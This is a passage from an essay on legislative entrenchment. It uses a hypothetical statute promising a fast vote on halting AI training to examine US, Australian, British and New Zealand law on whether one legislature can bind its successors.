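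The same court applied that approach to a far more divisive law in 2011. Republican legislators had called a committee meeting with less than two hours' notice to advance a bill limiting public employees' collective bargaining. A trial judge blocked the bill from taking effect after finding that the legislators had broken the state's open meetings law. In *State ex rel. Ozanne v. Fitzgerald*, a divided state Supreme Court threw out the judge's orders. In 1987, Alaska's highest court had likewise refused to decide whether legislators' closed meetings violated that state's open meetings statute.

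State judges enforce procedures that are in a constitution. Hawaii's constitution requires each house to read a bill three times on separate days. In 2021, the Hawaii Supreme Court struck down a law because legislators had replaced the contents of a bill about released prisoners with provisions on hurricane shelters without restarting the readings. State decisions like this one do not bind federal courts, but they suggest that judges care more about whether a procedure is in a constitution than about how firmly a legislature worded it.

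### A lawsuit over the cancelled AI vote

Suppose the House cancels the vote through a special rule and a member who supports the halt sues. The member first needs standing, meaning a personal injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy.

Members of Congress rarely have standing to sue over lost legislative power. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), the Supreme Court ruled that members who had voted against a law letting the president cancel individual spending items lacked standing to challenge it. The Heritage Foundation's *Rules Clause*, an entry in its guide to the Constitution, notes an exception for members whose votes a rule has "completely nullified". It says standing is unlikely if the chamber has already rejected the member's objection.

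The member could argue that the cancellation fits the exception because nobody will be able to vote on the halt. That argument has some force, but the House counted the member's vote on the special rule, and the member lost. A majority could also restore the vote whenever it wanted. In *Skaggs v. Carle* (1997), the D.C. Circuit dismissed a challenge to a House rule requiring a three-fifths vote for income tax increases, partly because a simple majority could waive the rule.

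It is also unclear whom the member could sue. Common Cause, a government-reform group, challenged the filibuster in 2012 with four House members and several people who would have benefited from a blocked immigration bill. The plaintiffs sued Vice President Joe Biden and three Senate officers because the Speech or Debate Clause made it hard to sue senators. The trial judge, in a passage that Point of Order quotes, found nothing in the Constitution that "expressly limits the Senate's power to determine its rules" on ending debate. In *Common Cause v. Biden* (2014), the D.C. Circuit dismissed the case for lack of standing because any injury came from the Senate itself, which was not a defendant. In 1969, the Supreme Court did let Adam Clayton Powell sue House employees after the House refused to seat him, but he had been elected and was relying on a limit in the Constitution.

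Even if the member had standing, the court would probably dismiss the case as not justiciable. The Heritage Foundation argues that the Constitution leaves such disputes to Congress by giving each chamber power over its own rules. *Metzenbaum* supports the same result for a statute with a rulemaking proviso. Deleting clause 7 of the example statute would remove one of that decision's two grounds, but the constitutional ground would remain.

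A dismissal would not settle whether the House had acted lawfully. Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce entrenched statutes, but they argue that a legislature can be legally bound even if no judge will enforce the obligation. The member would probably lose on the merits too. If the statute includes the proviso, the House would have used a power that the statute acknowledges. If it does not, the House could cite *Manigault* for the view that a legislature may disregard its own procedural laws.

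The remedy would be the hardest part. When Congress passes a law improperly, a court can refuse to enforce it, as the Fifth Circuit did for Texas. If the House cancelled the vote, no law would have passed, so the judge would have to order the House to act. No federal court appears to have ever ordered either chamber to hold a vote. The case would also take too long. Texas won its ruling almost four years after the House passed the spending bill, and the example statute allows only seven days.

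If Congress passed the halt, an AI developer would have a better chance in court than the member. The developer would have standing because the halt would restrict its business, and it could sue the agency enforcing the order. Under *Metzenbaum*, a complaint that the House had ignored the statute's timetable would probably fail, but a complaint about the quorum might succeed. Members might vote by proxy because they could not reach Washington within the week. If fewer than half of the House was physically present, a developer in Texas could ask a court to block the halt under the November 2026 ruling, unless the Supreme Court had overturned that ruling.

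## Should legislatures be allowed to entrench statutes?

American judges have said for two centuries that one legislature cannot bind the next, but they have rarely said why. Eule (1987), in *Temporal Limits on the Legislative Mandate*, found no real analysis in the Supreme Court decisions that relied on the maxim. Law professors have looked for a reason, and most think there is one. Doran (2018), in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*, lists 14 scholars who oppose entrenchment and only two, Posner and Vermeule, who defend it. Opinion is more evenly divided on the Senate's entrenched rules. Point of Order lists Robert Dove, a former Senate parliamentarian, among those who reject the objection to entrenching them.

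Supporters of the example statute might want to replace clause 7, the rulemaking proviso, with one that allows only a two-thirds majority to change the voting procedure. Scholars disagree about whether such a clause could have legal force and whether it should.

### The older case against entrenchment

Eule opposes entrenchment because he sees legislators as the voters' agents. The Constitution limits their mandate in both subject and time, and each election either renews their authority or gives it to someone else. Legislators who try to control what happens after the next election therefore exceed their mandate.

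Eule distinguished laws that forbid change forever from laws that set a special procedure for change, forbid it for a fixed period, or forbid it until some event occurs. Requiring a two-thirds vote to change the AI procedure would set a special procedure. On Eule's theory, that requirement would fail just as a permanent ban on change would, because a legislature can entrench laws in all these ways or in none.

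The theory has to explain why a constitution may bind later legislatures when a statute may not. Eule answered that the US Constitution came from the people, who elected state conventions specifically to decide whether to adopt lasting rules. He admitted that this distinction needs more defense than it usually gets. Noah Webster complained in the 1780s that conventions had mostly the same members as legislatures and were "neither wiser nor better".

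Posner and Vermeule attack the theory by comparing legislatures with companies. A company's directors are agents too, yet they can sign contracts that bind the company long after they leave. Eule replied that shareholders want directors to have this power, whereas the people do not want Congress to have it. Posner and Vermeule see no evidence for the claim about Congress. They acknowledge one real difference, that people choose to buy shares in a company with existing contracts, while nobody chooses to be born under existing laws. But they think this applies equally to ordinary statutes, which also govern people who never agreed to them.

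That answer overlooks that ordinary statutes are tolerable to people who never agreed to them because their own representatives can repeal them. Eule made roughly this point, arguing that a later Congress accepts an old statute by leaving it in place. Posner and Vermeule reply that repeal is politically difficult, so the earlier Congress has still burdened the later one. They are right about the burden, but a majority can still overcome political difficulty, which it could not do if the law forbade repeal.

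Michael Klarman's 1997 article *Majoritarian Judicial Review* makes an objection that does not depend on agency. Klarman called the practice "cross-temporal entrenchment" and condemned it, in words that Posner and Vermeule quote, as "inconsistent with the democratic principle that present majorities rule themselves". Klarman accepted that governing today unavoidably affects tomorrow. A majority that builds a dam, for example, changes the valley for its successors. But forbidding them to remove the dam gives the majority no further control over the present, and Klarman thought this extra control over the future was illegitimate.

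### What a legislature could gain by binding itself

Posner and Vermeule argued in 2002 that courts and scholars should discard the ban on entrenchment because none of the arguments for it succeeds. They think an entrenching statute is like a "mini-constitution" and can have the same advantages as a constitution. For example, a government could borrow more cheaply if lenders knew that repudiating the debt would take a supermajority.

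Members of a legislature could also make promises to each other. If they all agree that some military bases must close, but each expects to give in to local voters when the list comes out, they may all be better off limiting their own choices beforehand. Similarly, members who expect pressure to avoid a vote on an AI emergency might want to promise one in advance to make it harder to avoid.

Entrenchment would also give legislatures a wider choice of tools. Ordinary statutes last until repealed, and a legislature that wants more flexibility can add a sunset clause, which makes the law expire on a set date. Posner and Vermeule see entrenchment as the equivalent tool for subjects that need more stability. It could even leave later majorities better off than other ways of binding them would. For example, a Congress that wants to convince foreign adversaries of its resolve could station troops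 abroad, which a later government might find painful to reverse, or pass a large military budget that only a two-thirds vote could cut. A later majority might prefer to be bound by the budget.

They argue that entrenchment is one legislative tool among many, so anyone who wants to ban it must show that it does more harm than the tools legislatures already use. They do not claim that entrenchment is usually wise.

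### Can a statute lock itself?

As the first section explained, Posner and Vermeule would make the entrenching clause protect itself, so that a majority could not repeal it first. In a footnote, they report that the constitutional scholar David Strauss doubts this matters, because a clause need not mention itself if the legal system recognizes entrenched statutes, and mentioning itself won't help if the system doesn't. Posner and Vermeule say they need not choose between the two accounts, since entrenchment is possible on either. But on Strauss's account, whether entrenchment works depends on what officials in a given country accept as law rather than on how the clause is worded.

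Doran follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in accepting that logic does not rule out entrenchment, but he thinks the US Constitution's Rules of Proceedings Clause does. If Congress had required a two-thirds vote to repeal the AI statute, a later Congress could still repeal it with 51% in each chamber and the president's signature. The repeal would be "self-validating" because Congress decides for itself whether it has validly passed a measure. The two-thirds requirement would therefore bind only a Congress that chose to follow it.

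Posner and Vermeule leave open whether courts should enforce entrenched laws, and Sterk (2003), in *Retrenchment on Entrenchment*, considers their case incoherent for that reason. This criticism seems most damaging to their claims about the benefits of entrenchment. For example, a two-thirds requirement for repeal will not persuade a lender to accept a lower interest rate unless somebody will hold the government to it.

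Even so, a rule that courts don't enforce can last a long time. Senators confirmed in 1975 that their entrenched cloture rule prevented a simple majority from ending debate, and they followed it for decades before majorities began to work around it in 2013. *Parchment and Politics* (Levinson 2011) includes even constitutions and judicial review among the political arrangements that have to become entrenched against opposition. Doran's argument therefore shows that an entrenched statute would be weak but not meaningless, because it would depend on later legislators' willingness to follow it.

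A later majority might also leave the entrenchment clause in place and defeat the law indirectly. In Posner and Vermeule's bicycle example, it could order the park police to ignore cyclists, or fine any officer who ticketed one. Eule takes an example from the Book of Esther, in which King Ahasuerus ordered the killing of all the Jews in his kingdom and then regretted it, but no one could revoke a decree sealed with the king's ring. He therefore issued a second decree allowing the Jews to arm themselves and strike first, and by the biblical account more than 75,000 people died.

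A hostile majority could evade an entrenched AI statute by refusing to fund the office that certifies emergencies. Posner and Vermeule answer the general worry about evasion by saying that courts already deal with evasion of other laws. That is less reassuring for a guaranteed expedited vote, because judges are very reluctant to review how Congress runs itself.

### Equal legislatures and sunset clauses

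William Blackstone, Alexander Hamilton and the nineteenth-century treatise writer Thomas Cooley all held that successive legislatures have equal authority. A legislature that cannot repeal a predecessor's law appears to have less authority than that predecessor. Posner and Vermeule reply that if every legislature may entrench, each has the same formal power. Earlier legislatures would have more influence in practice, but they always do, because they face fewer existing commitments. Cooley feared that legislatures would entrench policy on one subject after another until their successors had nothing left to decide. Posner and Vermeule call this a confusion, because new subjects keep appearing, as AI has since Cooley's day.

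Serkin, in *Public Entrenchment through Private Law*, describes the division of power over time as zero-sum, so any power an earlier government gains to entrench its choices comes from later governments. This remains true even if every government has the same formal power to entrench.

Posner and Vermeule's best argument for allowing entrenchment compares it to sunset clauses, which everyone accepts. A sunset clause prevents a later legislature from keeping a law by doing nothing, just as an entrenching clause prevents it from ending a law by voting. Posner and Vermeule ask why the second is not a legitimate way to control the future if the first is. A critic might say that legislatures have a right to act by passing laws but no right to get what they want by doing nothing. Posner and Vermeule answer that this assumes the point in dispute.

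But a 51% majority can pass a law again after a sunset clause ends it, and can't change a law protected by a two-thirds lock. This difference is smaller in the Senate, where 41 senators can usually filibuster an attempt to renew an expired law. A sunset clause can therefore block a Senate majority almost as effectively as a lock, but only because of the filibuster, which is itself entrenched.

### Amending the Constitution by majority vote

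Article V of the Constitution normally requires two-thirds of both chambers to propose an amendment and three-quarters of the states to ratify it. Rappaport and McGinnis (2003) argue in *Symmetric Entrenchment* that legislative entrenchment would essentially let Congress pass constitutional amendments by majority vote.

Posner and Vermeule think this argument confuses entrenched statutes with constitutional amendments. An amendment can give the government new powers or abolish a constitutional right, but an entrenched statute can do neither, and a later amendment could override it. They add that Article V itself protects the states' equal representation in the Senate from amendment. If the framers could entrench parts of a constitution against later framers, they argue, legislatures should be able to entrench statutes against later legislatures.

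Their distinction is correct but does not remove the problem. Suppose 51% of each chamber and the president enacted a law that required a balanced budget and could be repealed only by a two-thirds vote. The Constitution leaves most decisions on taxes and spending to ordinary legislation, so this statute would do nearly everything a balanced-budget amendment would, without the approval of the states or a supermajority. The comparison with the framers also assumes that a legislature has the same kind of authority they had, which Eule denied.

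Part of the dispute is whether anything other than a constitution can bind a legislature. Posner and Vermeule say an earlier statute can. South Carolina's Supreme Court started from the opposite view when it considered a law requiring a two-thirds vote to remove or rename public monuments. The court's rule was that "there can be no limit" on the legislature's power to repeal laws except one in the state or federal constitution, as quoted in the Institute for Justice's *State Con Law Case of the Week*.

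Others question whether Article V is the only route to constitutional change. In *Countersupermajoritarianism*, a review of a later book by McGinnis and Rappaport, Bloom and Tebbe argue that a method of change the founders did not address can become established practice. This helps defenders of entrenchment only a little, because Congress has not developed a practice of obeying entrenched statutes.

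### What did Madison think?

Rappaport and McGinnis also argue from history that the framers adopted the traditional Anglo-American rule against entrenchment, so the "legislative Powers" that Article I gives to Congress never included a power to bind later Congresses.

Posner and Vermeule point out that Article I lists some other traditional limits on legislatures, including the ban on punishing people under laws passed after they acted. If the framers had thought that "legislative Powers" already contained the traditional limits, they would not have needed the list. Congress also did not treat all of Blackstone's rules as binding. Blackstone taught that repealing a repealing law revives the original law, and Congress abolished that rule by statute.

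Supporters and opponents of entrenchment both claim that James Madison agreed with them. In a letter to Thomas Jefferson of February 4, 1790, Madison divided political acts into constitutions, laws that the legislature cannot revoke at will, and ordinary laws. Posner and Vermeule take the second group as proof that Madison accepted entrenched statutes. But Madison wrote that these laws were irrevocable because they involved "stipulations", and then discussed public debts. He was answering Jefferson's proposal that each generation's laws and debts should lapse after 19 years. The letter therefore seems to be about agreements between the legislature and outside parties, which even opponents of entrenchment usually treat as a separate issue.

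Rappaport and McGinnis rely on other early remarks by Madison that they say are new to this debate. Madison certainly expressed the opposing view in July 1790, when the House was debating where to put the national capital. Some members worried that a later Congress would undo the choice, and Madison told them that Congress had no power to protect a law from repeal.

The historical evidence thus favors the opponents, although Posner and Vermeule doubt that it should decide the matter. They find it odd to argue that old legislation cannot bind a legislature because old legislative practice does. That is a good reply to someone who relies on tradition alone, but not to Rappaport and McGinnis, who claim that the Constitution itself contains the rule against entrenchment, since both sides agree that the Constitution binds Congress.

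### Majority rule and the gravel path

Posner and Vermeule answer Klarman by imagining two ways to keep bicycles out of a park. One Congress bans them and requires a two-thirds vote to repeal the ban. Another replaces the smooth concrete paths with gravel. In each case a later majority wants bicycles back but does not get them, because it lacks the votes for repeal or is unwilling to pay for new concrete. Nobody thinks the gravel violates majority rule, even if Congress laid it only to keep cyclists out. Posner and Vermeule conclude that the two-thirds requirement does not either, since institutions are as real as paths and both can be hard to change.

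Opponents of entrenchment treat it as different in kind from the lasting effects of ordinary laws. Doran attributes this view to Klarman, Sterk, and Roberts and Chemerinsky (*Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*, 2003). Eule had conceded that all laws entrench to some degree. For example, if Congress refuses to fund nuclear weapons in 1981, a later Congress can reverse the policy but cannot instantly have the weapons.

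The main question is whether it matters who decides if a change is worth making. A 51% majority can consider the price of new concrete and decide whether to pay it. Under a two-thirds lock, the same majority can fail to change a statute however much it wants to, because 34% of the members can refuse. This seems a real difference, and it supports Klarman, but it does not prove that the lock is wrong. Posner and Vermeule can still say that the benefits of commitment justify it. Constitutions also let minorities block majorities, and Posner and Vermeule accuse their opponents of making an argument that would condemn constitutions too.

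They add that majority rule is less clear than it sounds. With three or more options, a majority can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, so the result depends on who controls the order of voting.

Gilbert (2019), in *The Law and Economics of Entrenchment*, raises another doubt by arguing that majority rule can harm society when changing a law is costly. Suppose a new policy would benefit 51 people by $10 each and hurt 49 people by $10 each, and that switching costs $300, shared equally among all 100. Each member of the majority comes out $7 ahead and votes for the change, but the 100 people together lose $280. If two people then change their minds, the new majority switches back and the 100 lose another $280.

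Entrenchment would prevent this waste, but Gilbert argues that it is unnecessary when people can bargain easily. In the example, the 49 opponents together lose $637 and the 51 supporters gain $357, so the opponents could pay the supporters $400 to leave the policy alone, and everyone would be better off. The case for entrenchment is therefore strongest where policy might swing back and forth at high cost and the two sides cannot bargain.

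In 1995, McGinnis and Rappaport held that a chamber may adopt rules that stop a simple majority from passing certain laws, provided that a simple majority can amend or waive those rules, according to Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013). By this reasoning, the Senate could adopt a rule against all tax increases but could not forbid a majority to repeal it. The example statute passes this test because clause 7 lets a majority of either chamber change the procedure, but it would fail if a change required a two-thirds vote.

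### Interest groups and later information

An interest group might pay more for a law that its opponents cannot repeal, so a power to entrench could encourage lobbying. Posner and Vermeule reply that the group would not have to keep spending money to defend the law later. Over time, it might spend just as much to protect an ordinary statute.

Even if the spending is the same, the results may differ. A group that defends an ordinary law every year for ten years has to win ten times, and the public can benefit if the group loses once. If the law is entrenched, the group has to win only once, when it happens to be strong. Sterk objects to entrenchment partly for this reason and partly because it can be unfair between generations. Serkin describes a related temptation for governments to take an immediate gain and leave the burden to people who cannot yet vote.

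Critics also worry about what a temporary majority might lock in. Serkin notes that writers on the subject, including Roberts and Chemerinsky, have tended to use the death penalty and abortion as examples. Posner and Vermeule answer that a reckless majority can already give away the treasury or abolish the military, and nobody proposes removing the powers that allow this. They expect legislators to bind the future only when there is a strong consensus, but a simple majority is enough to enact the two-thirds lock in their own example. A country that has abolished its army can also start rebuilding it after the next election, while an entrenched mistake might have to stay in place for decades.

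Entrenchment also prevents later legislators from using what they have learned. In a book on political fallacies from the 1820s, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham objected that legislators who pass irrevocable laws decide questions for people who will know more than they do. Posner and Vermeule accept that this is a drawback, but they think it has to be weighed against the benefits of commitment in each case and so cannot justify a general ban.

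For AI, the answer depends on what the legislature locks in. A statute that permanently banned some kind of training would soon rest on outdated knowledge. This would be less of a problem with an entrenched promise of a vote, because members could use what they had learned by then and could still reject the halt. They would lose only the power to change the procedure if they later decided it was a bad idea, for instance because seven days had proved too short for a careful decision.

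### One threshold for passing and repealing

Rappaport and McGinnis think entrenched statutes are unconstitutional, but they do not think entrenchment is always bad. They propose a strong presumption in favor of symmetric entrenchment, in which passing a law takes the same supermajority as repealing it.

A chamber of 100 members shows the difference. In the table, each law passes with no votes to spare and every member votes.

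| Type of law | Votes needed to pass | Votes needed to repeal | Supporters who must switch before repeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary law | 51 | 51 | 2 |
| Law locked by a bare majority | 51 | 67 | 18 |
| Symmetrically entrenched law | 67 | 67 | 34 |

Suppose an election then replaces ten supporters with opponents. The law entrenched by a bare majority now has 41 supporters and 59 opponents. It could not pass today, but its opponents are eight votes short of repealing it. The symmetrically entrenched law still has majority support, with 57 votes.

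The last column shows that the symmetric law is the hardest of the three to repeal, because it starts with so much support. If opinion moved far enough, a majority would want to repeal it but be unable to, and Klarman's objection would apply to it too. Rappaport and McGinnis defend symmetric entrenchment by arguing that the higher threshold improves the quality of the laws that pass, and that this makes up for the danger of being unable to correct them.

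If entrenching a law takes 67 votes, a party with 51 seats needs 16 votes from the other side. Those members can demand changes or refuse, and they know they may be unable to repeal the law later. Without the 67-vote requirement, the party could protect its preferences from the next election, which Rappaport and McGinnis want to prevent.

Posner and Vermeule would let each Congress choose the threshold, since the best voting rule varies by subject. But they also expect Congress to entrench only where there is a strong consensus. If so, the symmetric condition would block few worthwhile entrenchments, because most would have the votes anyway. If Congress did try to entrench without such a consensus, the condition would stop the abuses that their critics fear.

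Rappaport and McGinnis hold that Congress may not entrench statutes at all, so Congress could not put their proposal into effect by passing a law with 67% support. That would presumably take a constitutional amendment. Their test is still useful for judging whether entrenching a statute would be fair. A party with 56 Senate seats that entrenched the AI procedure with only its own votes would fail the test, because it would need 11 more senators from the other side. Those votes may be easier to find before an emergency, when nobody knows whose training run the expedited vote would halt.

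### Entrenchment by other means

Legislatures can try to make their policies last without legally restricting repeal. Levinson and Sachs (2015), in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law*, distinguish formal entrenchment, which changes the legal rules for making or repealing laws, from functional entrenchment, which changes the politics.

Social Security, the US public pension program, is their example of a policy that has lasted without being entrenched. A simple majority could legally repeal it, but the program created a large group of people who depend on it and vote to defend it. President Franklin Roosevelt intended this, and boasted that "no damn politician" could ever scrap it.

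A party can also protect its policies by weakening its opponents. In 2011, Wisconsin's Republican legislature restricted public-sector unions, which generally support Democrats. This was the law whose passage the state's Supreme Court declined to undo. Levinson and Sachs report that the restrictions exempted every union that had endorsed the Republican governor.

In another of their examples, a coalition that expects to lose power wants its climate policy to survive. It could try to pass a constitutional amendment or an unrepealable statute, or rig the election rules. It could also create tradable emission permits, so that the companies holding them would lobby to keep the system, or hand the decisions to a sympathetic agency. Public law treats some of these strategies as illegitimate and others as ordinary politics, although all of them serve the same purpose.

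Serkin finds a similar pattern in local government. A city can commit its successors by signing a long contract, giving a conservation group permanent rights over land, borrowing, or allowing a developer to build on open space. Later governments can break a contract and pay damages, or use eminent domain, the power to take property for public use in return for compensation. But Serkin argues that escaping these commitments has become harder, partly because many states have restricted eminent domain. He would judge each commitment by weighing the benefit to people who rely on it against the loss of flexibility, while allowing for governments' tendency to ignore future costs.

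Some attempts of this kind fail. In 2011 Congress set limits on annual spending for the next decade, but Doran points out that later Congresses relaxed them in 2013, 2015 and 2018. Scholars disagree about why some laws last. William Eskridge and John Ferejohn argue that certain major statutes become entrenched through long public deliberation and skillful administration. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011), a reply to them, suggests that the environmental laws of the 1960s and 1970s survived partly because they were moderate compromises.

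These findings create difficulties for both camps. Opponents of entrenchment say that a ban keeps later majorities free, but the ban covers only explicit entrenchment, not the other methods that have protected Social Security for decades. To be consistent, opponents would have to object to much of ordinary politics or show that explicit entrenchment is worse. They can argue that it is easier to identify, a defense that Levinson and Sachs consider but do not find fully persuasive.

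The findings support Posner and Vermeule's claim that entrenchment is one device among many, but they also mean that a legislature would gain less from their reform, because Congress can already reassure lenders with contracts and protect a policy by giving people a stake in it. The case for explicit entrenchment is therefore strongest for promises that these methods cannot protect.

A promised vote may be one of them. Social Security has defenders because it sends people money every month. An emergency voting procedure benefits no one until there is an emergency, when the people with the most to lose from a halt would have a strong reason to lobby against the vote.

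## Has any country's legislature bound a later one by ordinary law?

American scholars mostly use hypothetical statutes to argue about entrenchment, because Congress has seldom tried it. Legislatures in Britain and in countries that inherited British parliamentary law have tried it more often, and judges there have sometimes had to decide whether it worked.

### Two theories of what Parliament can do to itself

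In the orthodox British view, Parliament can pass any law except one that its successors cannot repeal. The jurist A. V. Dicey gave the best-known defense of this view in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution*, first published in 1885. Dicey accepted that Parliaments had more than once tried to bind their successors, but wrote that "the endeavour has always ended in failure".

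Dicey's main examples come from the laws that created the United Kingdom. The Act of Union with Scotland required every professor at a Scottish university to subscribe to the Confession of Faith "in all time coming", but in 1853 Parliament released most of them from the duty. The Act of Union with Ireland joined the Churches of England and Ireland "for ever", and Parliament separated them again in 1869. These examples prove less than Dicey thought, because both Acts tried to fix the content of the law permanently and neither set a harder procedure for changing it.

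Dicey also recognized that a law can last without binding later Parliaments. In 1778, during the American Revolution, Parliament passed an Act giving up taxing its American colonies for revenue. Dicey predicted that no Parliament would ever repeal it, although nothing in law prevented repeal.

Later critics, notably the constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings, pointed out that judges who obey Acts of Parliament need some law to tell them what counts as an Act. Parliament can change that law like any other. If it provides that certain bills become law only after a referendum, then a bill passed without one is not an Act, and a judge who ignores it is not defying Parliament. According to this theory, Parliament can impose a manner-and-form requirement, a condition on how later laws must pass, even though it cannot permanently prevent later Parliaments from legislating on a subject.

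Young (2023) reviews both theories in *Constitutional entrenchment and parliamentary sovereignty* and concludes that nobody knows whether British courts would strike down an Act that broke such a requirement. Parliament has never imposed one on its own power to legislate.

### A referendum clause that held

The leading case on manner and form is the Privy Council's *Attorney-General for New South Wales v Trethowan* (1932). The Labor Party wanted to abolish the Legislative Council, the appointed upper house of the Australian state of New South Wales. In 1929, while Labor was in opposition, the legislature added section 7A to the state's Constitution Act. Under it, no bill to abolish the Council or alter its powers could go to the governor for royal assent until a majority of those voting in a referendum had approved it. The referendum had to be held at least two months after both houses passed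 the bill.

Subsection 6 extended the same requirement to any bill repealing section 7A. This is the self-protecting clause that Posner and Vermeule recommend.

Labor won the next election and got two bills through both houses, one repealing section 7A and the other abolishing the Council. It did not put either to a referendum. Members of the Council sued, and the state's Supreme Court barred ministers and the Council's president from presenting the bills for assent. The High Court of Australia upheld that order by three votes to two in *Attorney-General for the State of New South Wales v Trethowan* (1931). The Privy Council in London, then Australia's final court of appeal, agreed.

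The state's ministers had argued that a legislature has no power "to shackle or control its successors". The Privy Council did not rule on that as a general principle. It held that the answer depended entirely on section 5 of the Colonial Laws Validity Act 1865, a statute of the Parliament in London. Section 5 gave colonial legislatures full power to make laws about their own constitution, powers and procedure, provided they did so "in such manner and form" as any law in force required. Section 7A was a law in force, so a repeal without a referendum would have exceeded the legislature's powers. Strictly, the Parliament in London bound the new legislature by requiring it to follow its predecessor's procedural laws until it repealed them in the prescribed way.

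The self-protecting clause was necessary too. The original constitution of New South Wales required special majorities for changes to the Council, but nothing protected that requirement, and the legislature repealed it with an ordinary Act in 1857. Queensland had a similar two-thirds rule and repealed it the same way in 1908. Its legislature then abolished the upper house in 1922, although voters had rejected this in a referendum five years earlier. New South Wales held a referendum on abolition in 1961, but voters rejected it and the Council still exists.

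Justice Edward McTiernan, one of two dissenters on the High Court of Australia, objected that the majority was letting a state legislature do what Parliament in London could not do without giving up its sovereignty. Justice Owen Dixon, in the majority, answered that the state's legislature had never been sovereign, because its powers came from statutes.

Dixon also considered what would happen if the British Parliament passed a clause like section 7A. If someone sued before the monarch had assented to a repeal, Dixon thought, the courts would have to declare it unlawful to present the bill for assent without a referendum. If the monarch had already assented, the courts might have to consider whether Parliament had exercised its power in the required way, a question Dixon left open.

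The rule in *Trethowan* covers only laws about a legislature's own constitution, powers and procedure, so a state could not use it to protect a traffic law, for example. The rule still applies to the states under the Australia Act 1986. In 2003 the High Court relied on it to stop Western Australia from replacing its law on electoral districts, because the bills had passed the upper house without the absolute majority that the existing law required.

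A version of the example statute might bind later legislatures in an Australian state, since it deals with parliamentary procedure. In the United States, the Constitution's Rules of Proceedings Clause, which lets each house set its own rules, weighs against treating such a statute as binding.

### Three British cases

*Ellen Street Estates v Minister of Health* (1934) is the usual authority against the manner-and-form theory. A 1919 Act set compensation rules for land taken by public authorities and provided that inconsistent provisions in other Acts would have no effect. The Housing Act 1925 set less generous terms for slum property. The Court of Appeal applied the 1925 Act, and Lord Justice Maugham stated the orthodox view that Parliament cannot bind itself "as to the form of subsequent legislation". But the 1919 Act had not required a referendum or a special majority to change its rules,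 so the judges did not have to decide whether such a requirement would bind a later Parliament.

In the *Factortame* litigation, by contrast, an earlier Act prevailed over a later one. The European Communities Act 1972 required courts to apply every Act "passed or to be passed" subject to European law. The Merchant Shipping Act 1988 then restricted foreign ownership of British-registered fishing boats, and Spanish-controlled companies challenged the restrictions as a breach of European law. In 1990 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ordered the government not to enforce the restrictions against those companies.

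Young doubts that Parliament could repeat this for another subject. Lawyers still disagree about why it worked. One reason may be that the European institutions could enforce the treaties against Britain. Judges have since developed a category of "constitutional statutes", which a later Act cannot repeal by implication. But Parliament can override them in clear words, as Congress can with an express-repeal clause. Parliament repealed the 1972 Act by ordinary legislation when Britain left the European Union.

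The third case, *Jackson v Attorney General* (2005), concerned a ban on hunting with dogs that the House of Commons had passed without the House of Lords' consent, using the Parliament Acts of 1911 and 1949. The judges upheld the ban, and several added remarks that were not needed to decide the case. Lord Steyn suggested that "in exceptional circumstances" courts might refuse to accept an Act abolishing judicial review. Lord Hope said it is "no longer right" to say that Parliament's freedom to legislate has no qualification (quoted in Ekins, *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom*).

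Those two remarks concern limits that judges might place on Parliament, so they don't help one Parliament bind the next. Lady Hale, however, reasoned that if Parliament can redefine itself "downwards", by dispensing with the consent of the Lords, it may also be able to redefine itself "upwards", by requiring a referendum or a special majority for certain laws. Later courts don't have to follow that suggestion. Young points out that the Parliament Acts made it easier to pass laws, and that a court might be warier of a requirement that made it harder.

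### How Britain got around a two-thirds rule in a day

Before 2011, British prime ministers could in practice call an election when it suited them. The Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, passed by a coalition of Conservatives and Liberal Democrats, scheduled elections every five years. An early election could be held only if the government lost a vote of no confidence and no new government won the Commons' confidence within 14 days, or if a motion for an early election won votes equal to two-thirds of all seats, including vacant ones. With 650 seats, the motion needed 434 votes, so an abstention had the same effect as a vote against.

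| Date | What MPs voted on | For–against | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 19, 2017 | Motion for an early election | 522–13 | 434 | Passed |
| September 4, 2019 | Motion for an early election | 298–56 | 434 | Failed |
| September 9, 2019 | Motion for an early election | 293–46 | 434 | Failed |
| October 28, 2019 | Motion for an early election | 299–70 | 434 | Failed |
| October 29, 2019 | Bill setting an election for December 12 | 438–20 | Simple majority | Passed |

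In 2017 the requirement made no difference, because the main opposition party also voted for an election. UK Parliament's *MPs to vote on an early general election* records the large majority in favour. In 2019 the requirement did make a difference, for eight weeks. Boris Johnson led a minority government trying to take Britain out of the European Union, and opposition parties did not want an election that might let the country leave without an agreement. The first motion fell well short of the votes it needed, as UK Parliament's *MPs vote against motion for an early general election* shows.

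The third motion, on October 28, received 299 votes to 70 but fell 135 short of the threshold. Labour abstained, according to DW's *UK Parliament again rejects early election* (2019). Johnson immediately said he would introduce a short bill instead. RTÉ explained that the bill needed only a simple majority.

The Commons passed the bill the next day by 438 votes to 20, according to WordDisk's *Early Parliamentary General Election Act 2019*. Its main clause set an election for December 12 "in consequence of the passing of this Act". A second clause treated that date as if it had been set under the 2011 Act, so Parliament did not have to repeal anything. The bill became law on October 31, and the election took place on December 12.

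The bill's 438 votes would have carried the two-thirds motion, so the final vote did not show a narrow majority overruling a large minority. By then the European Union had agreed to postpone Britain's departure, and Labour had dropped its opposition to an election. But Labour also had less to gain by holding out, because it could not block a bill by abstaining, as it could a motion.

The bypass worked because the two-thirds rule applied to a motion in the Commons and did not limit Parliament's power to pass Acts. The drafters could have tried to extend the rule to any bill for an early election, but no British court has enforced such a clause. In 2022 Parliament repealed the 2011 Act and returned the power to call elections to the monarch, acting at the prime minister's request.

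The Johnson government's bill passed both houses and received royal assent in three days, less than half the time the example statute allows for a vote.

### New Zealand's reserved provisions and the water clause

New Zealand has protected some of its election rules since 1956. Section 268 of the Electoral Act 1993 now lists these "reserved provisions", which include the length of the parliamentary term, the voting age, the secret ballot and parts of the system for drawing electoral districts. Changing them requires the votes of 75% of all members of Parliament or a majority in a referendum.

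Section 268 does not protect itself, so a simple majority could repeal it one day and lower the voting age the next, much as Queensland's legislature removed its two-thirds rule in 1908. No New Zealand majority has done this. Governments that wanted a longer parliamentary term held referendums in 1967 and 1990 and accepted defeat in both. The parties agreed unanimously on the original list, and each has reason to fear what the other might do to the election rules without it.

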